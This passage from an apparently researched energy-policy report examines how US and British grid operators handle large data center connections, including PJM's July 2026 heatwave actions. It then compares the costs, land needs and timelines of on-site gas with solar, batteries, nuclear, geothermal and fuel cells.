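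The cuts also would not always be short. PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026) shows that PJM called on some customers to reduce their electricity use for eight hours on July 2 and up to nine the next day. A battery sized for the average cut in the Duke estimate would have run out by midafternoon.

Electric cars, heating and new factories will also use some of the spare capacity. A flexible data center still needs its own substation, so the policy would help most where the local equipment is ready and the developer is waiting for distant lines or power plants.

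Flexible connections would at first reduce the number of on-site gas plants more than they would reduce emissions. Based on Rhodium's results, the extra grid power that data centers use in 2030 would come largely from existing coal and gas plants and emit about as much as on-site gas. The emissions benefit would come later, if cleaner plants join the grid and the data center has no gas plant of its own to keep running.

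### What happened in PJM in July 2026

With a heatwave forecast, PJM asked the US Department of Energy on June 27 for authority to make data centers and other large customers switch to their own generators. The department agreed on June 30. It extended the authority on July 3, and its *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) describes the switch as a last resort, for use just before or during forced blackouts. Hospitals, emergency call centers and similar sites were exempt.

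PJM's customers would have drawn a record 168.2 GW on the evening of July 2 if PJM had not paid some of them to cut their use by about 6.1 GW, according to the preliminary figures Hanson cites. At 5:32 p.m., PJM warned large customers that it might direct them to use their generators, which meant they had to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. PJM issued another warning the next evening, for Dominion's area only (PJM, 2026).

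PJM never gave the order, according to its spokesperson, Jeffrey Shields, quoted in *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (Storrow, 2026). The Energy Department says conditions on July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to give it. PJM obtained the authority again for a second heatwave in mid-July but had still not used it, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

Some coverage gave a different impression. According to Hale's headline, the Energy Department told data centers to use their generators, and Alexander (2026), in *Heatwaves intensify data centre crisis*, wrote that PJM had asked large customers to switch to generators. She also cites 1,799 hours of generator use beyond permitted limits, but those hours were probably at power stations, which had their own emergency order relaxing pollution limits. PJM (2026) had to report every unit that relied on that order, and the two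 it listed for July 6 were at ordinary power stations.

Some data centers did burn diesel, though. Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026) describes generators running at a Digital Realty site in Ashburn on July 3. The company was taking part in PJM's program that pays customers to use less grid power. Data centers are only about 5% of enrolled customers, so they probably provided a small part of the 6.1 GW.

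July therefore did not test whether data centers would switch to backup power on command. On July 22, a grid fault caused nearly 4 GW of data centers in Virginia to disconnect and start their backup supplies without instruction. PJM says the event was the largest of its kind in its history and caused large swings in voltage and frequency, but no serious reliability problems. The data centers clearly had the equipment to leave the grid quickly, but a flexible connection would require them to do so in an orderly way, when the operator asks and by the amount it asks for.

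On June 30, two days before the record, PJM's members rejected every option for mandatory curtailment of new large customers, according to Keel Infra (2026). They instead supported a plan to buy more generating capacity.

### Diesel, gas or batteries

A flexible data center can cut its demand on the grid by delaying work, moving it to another site or using batteries. It can also keep every computer running and start its backup generators. The Center for Progressive Reform says these are largely Tier 2 diesel engines, which meet an older and looser US emissions standard.

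For a 1 GW data center that gives up 0.25% of its yearly grid power and replaces it with diesel:

1. The generators produce 21.9 gigawatt-hours a year.
2. At about 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they emit roughly 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An on-site gas plant running all year emits about 4.2 million.
3. The Tier 2 limit is 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. At that rate they emit about 150 short tons, mostly nitrogen oxides.
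4. A 1 GW simple-cycle plant with catalysts emits about 310 short tons of nitrogen oxides over a full year.

Diesel backup would therefore have little effect on the climate but could harm people living nearby. In roughly 85 hours, it could release about half as much nitrogen oxide as a well-controlled gas plant releases in a year. Many of those hours would fall on hot afternoons, when ozone is already high. Regulators could prevent most of this pollution by requiring batteries or exhaust catalysts as a condition of the flexible connection.

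Developers could also use gas plants to provide the flexibility. A plant burns little gas if the grid can cut supply for only 85 hours a year, but it has to run almost constantly if a 1,000 MW site may draw only 100 MW from the grid, as in the Texas example. Both arrangements count as flexible, so a policy meant to reduce on-site gas has to limit how much power the grid can withhold and for how long.

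### The federal orders on large connections

The United States still has no national rule for connecting large customers to the grid. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to consider one. FERC began with what it calls a "pre-proposal," a set of questions that comes before a proposed rule.

FERC also acted region by region. FERC (2026) said in April that it had ordered PJM in December to write clearer rules for data centers beside power plants, and that in January it had approved a new process for very large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid in the central states. On June 18, FERC (2026) ordered PJM to defend or change its rules. It sent similar orders to the other five regional operators under its authority, according to Hissom (2026).

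These orders give guidance on what the operators' rules should contain but do not impose one national tariff (Willkie, 2026). Each operator must justify its current terms or reform them. FERC probably chose this route because it takes less time than writing a national rule and is harder to challenge in court. The original docket was still active in August, according to Insight Engine's *Interconnection Of Large Loads To The Interstate Transmission System*.

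The orders could shorten some waits, but their effect on gas is uncertain. FERC does not decide which fuels power plants burn, and Hissom describes placing data centers beside power plants as a main part of its strategy. A developer could respond by building a gas plant next door and buying a smaller grid connection. The orders also do not cover ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas and is largely outside FERC's authority. Texas has about two-fifths of the data center gas capacity in Global Energy Monitor's count.

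### Ofgem's reform in Britain

Britain is combining several of these policies in an Ofgem program with three parts. Curate is meant to keep unviable projects out of the queue, Plan is meant to help the government put strategic projects first, and Connect is meant to speed up the physical connections.

Under Curate, Ofgem has proposed a commitment fee for data centers and milestones that projects would have to meet. The consultation closed on September 16, 2026, and the proposals have no results yet. Alexander reports that the government has separately suggested writing flexible demand into data centers' connection agreements. That would raise the same question about diesel in Britain as in PJM.

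Removing weak projects could help more in Britain than in Ohio. Britain's queue holds 75.8 GW of data centers, almost nine times what NESO expects to be connected in 2036, and many of those projects have contracts that reserve capacity. If Ofgem can cancel the contracts of projects that miss their milestones, developers who are ready to build could take their places. Where the reserved capacity depends on unbuilt lines, those developers would move up the queue but still have to wait for construction.

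## Whether solar, batteries or nuclear power could replace on-site gas

At a sunny American site, solar panels and batteries could replace about 90% of the gas an off-grid data center would otherwise burn. They would cover roughly 33 square miles for each gigawatt of demand and raise the cost of electricity by more than a third. Replacing half the gas would raise the cost by only about a tenth, yet few developers are doing even that. New reactors will arrive too late to compete with piston engines, geothermal plants are still small, and most fuel cells run on natural gas.

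BloombergNEF says renewables have played an "extremely limited role" at data centers because they need more land than gas and are less dispatchable, meaning operators cannot turn them up on demand.

### Land, panels and batteries for one gigawatt

A data center that draws a steady 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. For a site near Las Vegas, a rough estimate goes as follows:

1. Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) finds that 5 GW of fixed panels and 17 GWh of batteries can supply a steady 1 GW on an average day. The data center would therefore take about 7 GWh straight from the panels and 17 GWh from the batteries.
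2. Cloudy and winter days fall short of the average, so this system would probably supply about 90% of the year's electricity. With 6 GW of panels, Ember gets to 97%.
3. If solar supplies only half the electricity, it has to deliver 12 GWh a day. Since about 7 GWh of that needs no storage, the batteries shrink to 5 GWh.
4. A solar farm takes up 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels, the figure used in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*.

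The last column of the table assumes that the gas plant emits 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

| Share from solar | Panels | Batteries | Land for panels | Carbon dioxide a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Only to smooth demand | None | 4.2 million tonnes |
| 50% | 2.5 GW | 5 GWh | 16 square miles | 2.1 million tonnes |
| 75% | 4 GW | 11 GWh | 26 square miles | 1.1 million tonnes |
| 90% | 5 GW | 17 GWh | 33 square miles | 0.4 million tonnes |
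| 97% | 6 GW | 17 GWh | 39 square miles | 0.1 million tonnes |

Raising the solar share saves fuel but hardly shrinks the gas plant, because after several cloudy days the batteries are empty and the generators have to carry the whole load. However, the batteries could replace some of the spare generators.

BloombergNEF is plainly right about the land solar needs. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a 500 MW site that gets 90% of its power from the sun. The panels cover 19.7 square miles, the batteries 0.12 and the gas generators 0.04. A 1 GW site would need 39 square miles of panels, somewhat more than in the table.

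If Amazon filled its roughly 8,000-acre site in Pecos County with solar panels, they would support about 0.4 GW of steady demand, less than a tenth of the planned gas plant's nominal 5 GW. Supplying 90% of 5 GW would take about 163 square miles, or 3% of the county. West Texas has enough land, but a developer would have to buy or lease it from many owners, and a single refusal could split the site.

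The price of land matters much less. *Speed-to-Power* finds that land prices would have to rise sixfold before land cost as much as maintaining the batteries, which is itself a small expense.

### What the mixes cost

The best-known study of these mixes was done in 2024 by people at the payments company Stripe and two energy firms. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, their summary in North American Clean Energy, reports that a system with 44% solar cost nearly the same as gas alone. One with 90% solar cost $23 more per megawatt-hour, or about $50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided.

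Prices have changed a good deal since then:

- Batteries are much cheaper. The global average price of a complete system fell by 31% in 2025, to $117 per kilowatt-hour, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025). On 17 GWh of batteries, that would save roughly $13 per megawatt-hour of electricity.
- Gas plants are more expensive. EnergyNow (2026) reports that the average US combined-cycle project cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025, up from less than $1,500 in 2023. Wood Mackenzie expects turbine prices to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times their 2019 level. This does less for solar than it seems to, because a hybrid site needs a gas plant too.
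- American solar farms are losing a subsidy. A law signed in July 2025 shortened the period in which they can qualify for federal tax credits, according to Morgan Lewis' *2026 US data centers and energy key trends shaping power demand* (2026). Missing out on a 30% credit for 5 GW of panels would add about $25 per megawatt-hour.

The next table updates the comparison without any tax credit. Its baseline is the earlier estimate of $120 per megawatt-hour for engines that run for 15 years, including $45 for gas and maintenance. Solar power costs $45, near the bottom of the $40 to $98 range that Gas Outlook (2026) cites from the financial firm Lazard. Storing it adds $65, according to an Ember estimate reported in Balkan Green Energy News' *Solar has become dispatchable anytime at low cost*.

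| Share from solar | Cost per megawatt-hour | Extra cost over gas alone | Extra cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | None | None |
| 50% | $134 | $14 | About $60 |
| 75% | $152 | $32 | About $90 |
| 90% | $164 | $44 | About $100 |
| 97% | $174 | $54 | About $120 |

Solar power used as it is generated costs about the same as power from the engines, so getting the first 30% or so from solar adds almost no cost. Almost all the extra cost comes from storing power for the night. Raising the solar share from 90% to 97% avoids little additional carbon, at about $300 a tonne. The figures could be around $8 too high for sites where batteries replace spare engines, or too low for developers who pay US tariffs on imported batteries.

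A 1 GW site with 90% solar would cost about $385 million a year more than one that used only gas. For a company earning $11 billion a year from renting out its computers, that is 3.5% of revenue.

Replacing gas completely is much harder. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) puts the cost of supplying a 627 MW data center in West Texas at $130 per megawatt-hour with solar and batteries, before tax credits, and $61 with a combined-cycle gas plant. But the $61 doesn't include backup for the gas plant, which would be out of service up to 9% of the time, and solar and batteries would fall short during several cloudy days in a row.

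*Speed-to-Power* requires its solar systems to meet the full load in 99% of hours. In West Texas the cost rises to $330 per megawatt-hour, or $270 with a design that avoids inverters by distributing direct current. The longest cloudy spell determines most of that cost, because the developer has to buy enough panels and batteries to get through it. Costs can therefore differ greatly between two places with nearly the same annual sunshine. The estimate is $210 for a dry site in western Colorado and $610 for a foggy one in northern California.

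BloombergNEF's point about dispatchability is therefore a strong objection to solar power alone but a much weaker one to a hybrid. A gas plant that supplies a tenth of the year's electricity saves the developer most of the cost of preparing for bad weather. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes using hydrogen stored in salt caverns instead. This could eventually work, but only at sites with suitable geology.

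### Projects in 2025 and 2026

The largest test is in Abu Dhabi. The state-owned company Masdar is building 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock, according to Modern Power Systems' *Aiming for round the clock GW scale PV in Abu Dhabi*. Masdar hopes to finish as soon as 2027, about two years after breaking ground. Sungrow (2026) announced in May that it would supply 7.5 GWh of the batteries. The project costs about $6 billion, not much more than the roughly $5 billion that an off-grid gas plant of the same size costs in the US.

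The plant will generate only solar power, but it will send that power over the public grid to a data center and other customers. The grid can cover any shortfall, so the project will not prove that an isolated data center can run this way. Abu Dhabi's utilities are also building a 1 GW gas plant in the same region, partly for data centers.

American examples are smaller or depend on the grid:

- Crusoe, a cloud company, has built a small off-grid data center with the battery recycler Redwood Materials, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. It is designed to run on solar power and batteries, so nearly all of its electricity should be clean.
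- Google is developing a campus near Haskell, Texas, with batteries on site. Its parent company agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, the developer of the battery system, as CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026) reports.
- Google will also buy power from 86 MW of solar panels and two kinds of battery at a former coal mine in West Virginia, due to open in stages between 2028 and 2030 (Miller (2026), in *From Coal Mine to Clean Energy Hub*). The panels would probably average less than 20 MW, under 2% of what a 1 GW data center uses.
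- Cloverleaf is combining wind, solar, batteries, nuclear power and gas for an OpenAI and Oracle site in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The gas plant is meant to run mainly at peak times, and the site will have a grid connection.
- Soluna builds data centers beside existing wind and solar farms, mostly in Texas, and has about 6.3 GW planned. It increasingly chooses sites near gas pipelines so that it can add generators.

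Latitude Media's *Building clean power for data centers in a gas-obsessed market* (2026) is the source for the last two cases and doesn't give a clean share for either. In August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data center running on his 90% design, and no large data center using it has opened in the US yet.

Cleanview found the same pattern in its first survey. Most of the developers' press releases mentioned renewables, but about 75% of the generating equipment it could identify, or 23 GW, ran on gas. Almost none of the developers planned to build renewables in the short term.

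BloombergNEF has tracked 4.9 GW of battery storage planned beside fossil-fuel plants at data centers, about 32% of all the on-site storage announced worldwide (Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries*). Those batteries mostly smooth sudden swings in demand and are too small to power a site through the night. But solar panels would be easier to add later at a site that already has batteries and the controls to run them.

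### Nuclear, geothermal and fuel cells

The dates below are for a developer who starts at the end of 2026. They are based on published construction times and companies' own targets, which nuclear projects in particular often miss.

| Source of power | Realistic first power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Piston engines | 2028 | Gas supply |
| Fuel cells | 2027–2028 | Usually run on natural gas |
| Solar, batteries and backup gas | Late 2028 | Land |
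| Restarted reactors | 2027–2029 | Very few exist |
| Advanced geothermal | 2028–2030 | Small projects, mostly in the West |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | Late 2030 to mid-2031 | Equipment and construction |
| Small modular reactors | Early to mid-2030s | None in commercial use in the US |

Restarting a closed reactor is the quickest way to get more nuclear power. Constellation Energy aims to restart Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 2027, and Microsoft will buy the output. NextEra Energy aims to restart Duane Arnold in Iowa in early 2029, with Google as the main customer. The two reactors total about 1.4 GW, less than 1% of the gas capacity planned at US data centers, and hardly any other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The power is not especially cheap either. The consultant Arif Gasilov cites an estimate of $100 to $140 per megawatt-hour for Three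 Mile Island, including transmission.

Companies hope to build small modular reactors largely in factories. Data center operators have signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of them, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to the IEA figures in Modern Power Systems. Under such agreements, a buyer typically owes nothing if the reactor is never built. An industry source in ITPro's *Could all data centers go solar?* expects the first to operate around 2030 and calls them "a next-decade solution." They could eventually replace a gas plant that was still running in 2035, but they are not yet an alternative for a developer ordering a gas plant now.

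Advanced geothermal companies drill into hot rock and circulate water through it, which produces steady power on very little land. Fervo Energy, the leading American developer, planned to start its first 100 MW in Utah in 2026 and reach 500 MW by 2028. Geothermal is probably the best clean match for a data center's steady demand, but the full Utah project would supply only half the power a 1 GW campus needs.

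Developers can get fuel cells sooner than any of these. Judging by their efficiency, fuel cells that run on natural gas emit 7 to 20% less carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour than piston engines. Adding solar panels to the engines could cut emissions much more. The main environmental advantage of fuel cells is less local air pollution, because they have no flame and so produce very little nitrogen oxide.

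### Why developers still choose gas

Supporters of hybrids argue that the main obstacle is habit. Brian Janous, a Cloverleaf co-founder who used to work at Microsoft, told Latitude Media that clean power is often faster to build than a very large gas plant. Customers are not asking for it now, he said, but "at some point they will care again." Janous sells such projects, so he is probably optimistic about their speed.

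*Speed-to-Power* offers more independent support. It adds the value of lost computing time to the cost of electricity, pricing each hour of an AI chip at $2.40. On that measure, off-grid solar with batteries is the cheapest option in 85% of US locations, or about 55% if a gas plant takes three years instead of four. The result depends on comparing solar, which takes 24 months, with slow gas turbines. Solar would have little or no head start over piston engines, which the study does not model.

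Data centers may not need the almost perfect reliability that developers seek from gas. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that developers choose gas partly to achieve 99.999% uptime, which allows about five minutes of outages a year. *Speed-to-Power* finds that the extra computing gained by reaching even 99.9% uptime with solar and batteries is not worth the cost anywhere in the US. Companies that train AI models are the most likely to accept lower reliability.

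Developers also have sound reasons to prefer gas. A gas plant fits on a few dozen acres, so it can go on land the developer already owns. Lenders know how to value it, and the owner can sell or move the engines if the project fails. Reinhardt says operators will want "ironclad evidence" before they rely on a power source that varies with the weather. He puts the cost of a complete 500 MW site, including its computers, at $25 billion to $30 billion, which is a lot to risk on an unfamiliar design.

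Plans to move to the grid also make solar less attractive. Panels last 25 years or more, and a developer that expects a connection in five years has little time to recover their cost unless it can then sell the surplus. This could explain why so few developers install even the first 30% of solar, which would cost almost nothing extra but require about 10 square miles per gigawatt.

Hybrids also work less well in cloudy places. Ember finds that solar and batteries could get only 62% of the way to constant power in Birmingham, England, so hybrids are a poor fit for Britain. They also suit Ohio and Pennsylvania less well than Texas. But if developers built 30% of the planned US plants, and those in Texas (about two-fifths of the total) got half their power from solar, emissions would fall by about 21 to 25 million tonnes a year.

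Developers are unlikely to do this without some pressure, since a half-solar site would cost about $120 million a year more per gigawatt and take longer to assemble, but they can easily afford the extra cost. A state that wanted to allow on-site gas could make solar panels a condition of the permit where land is available, or limit how much gas the plant may burn each year and let the developer decide how to comply.
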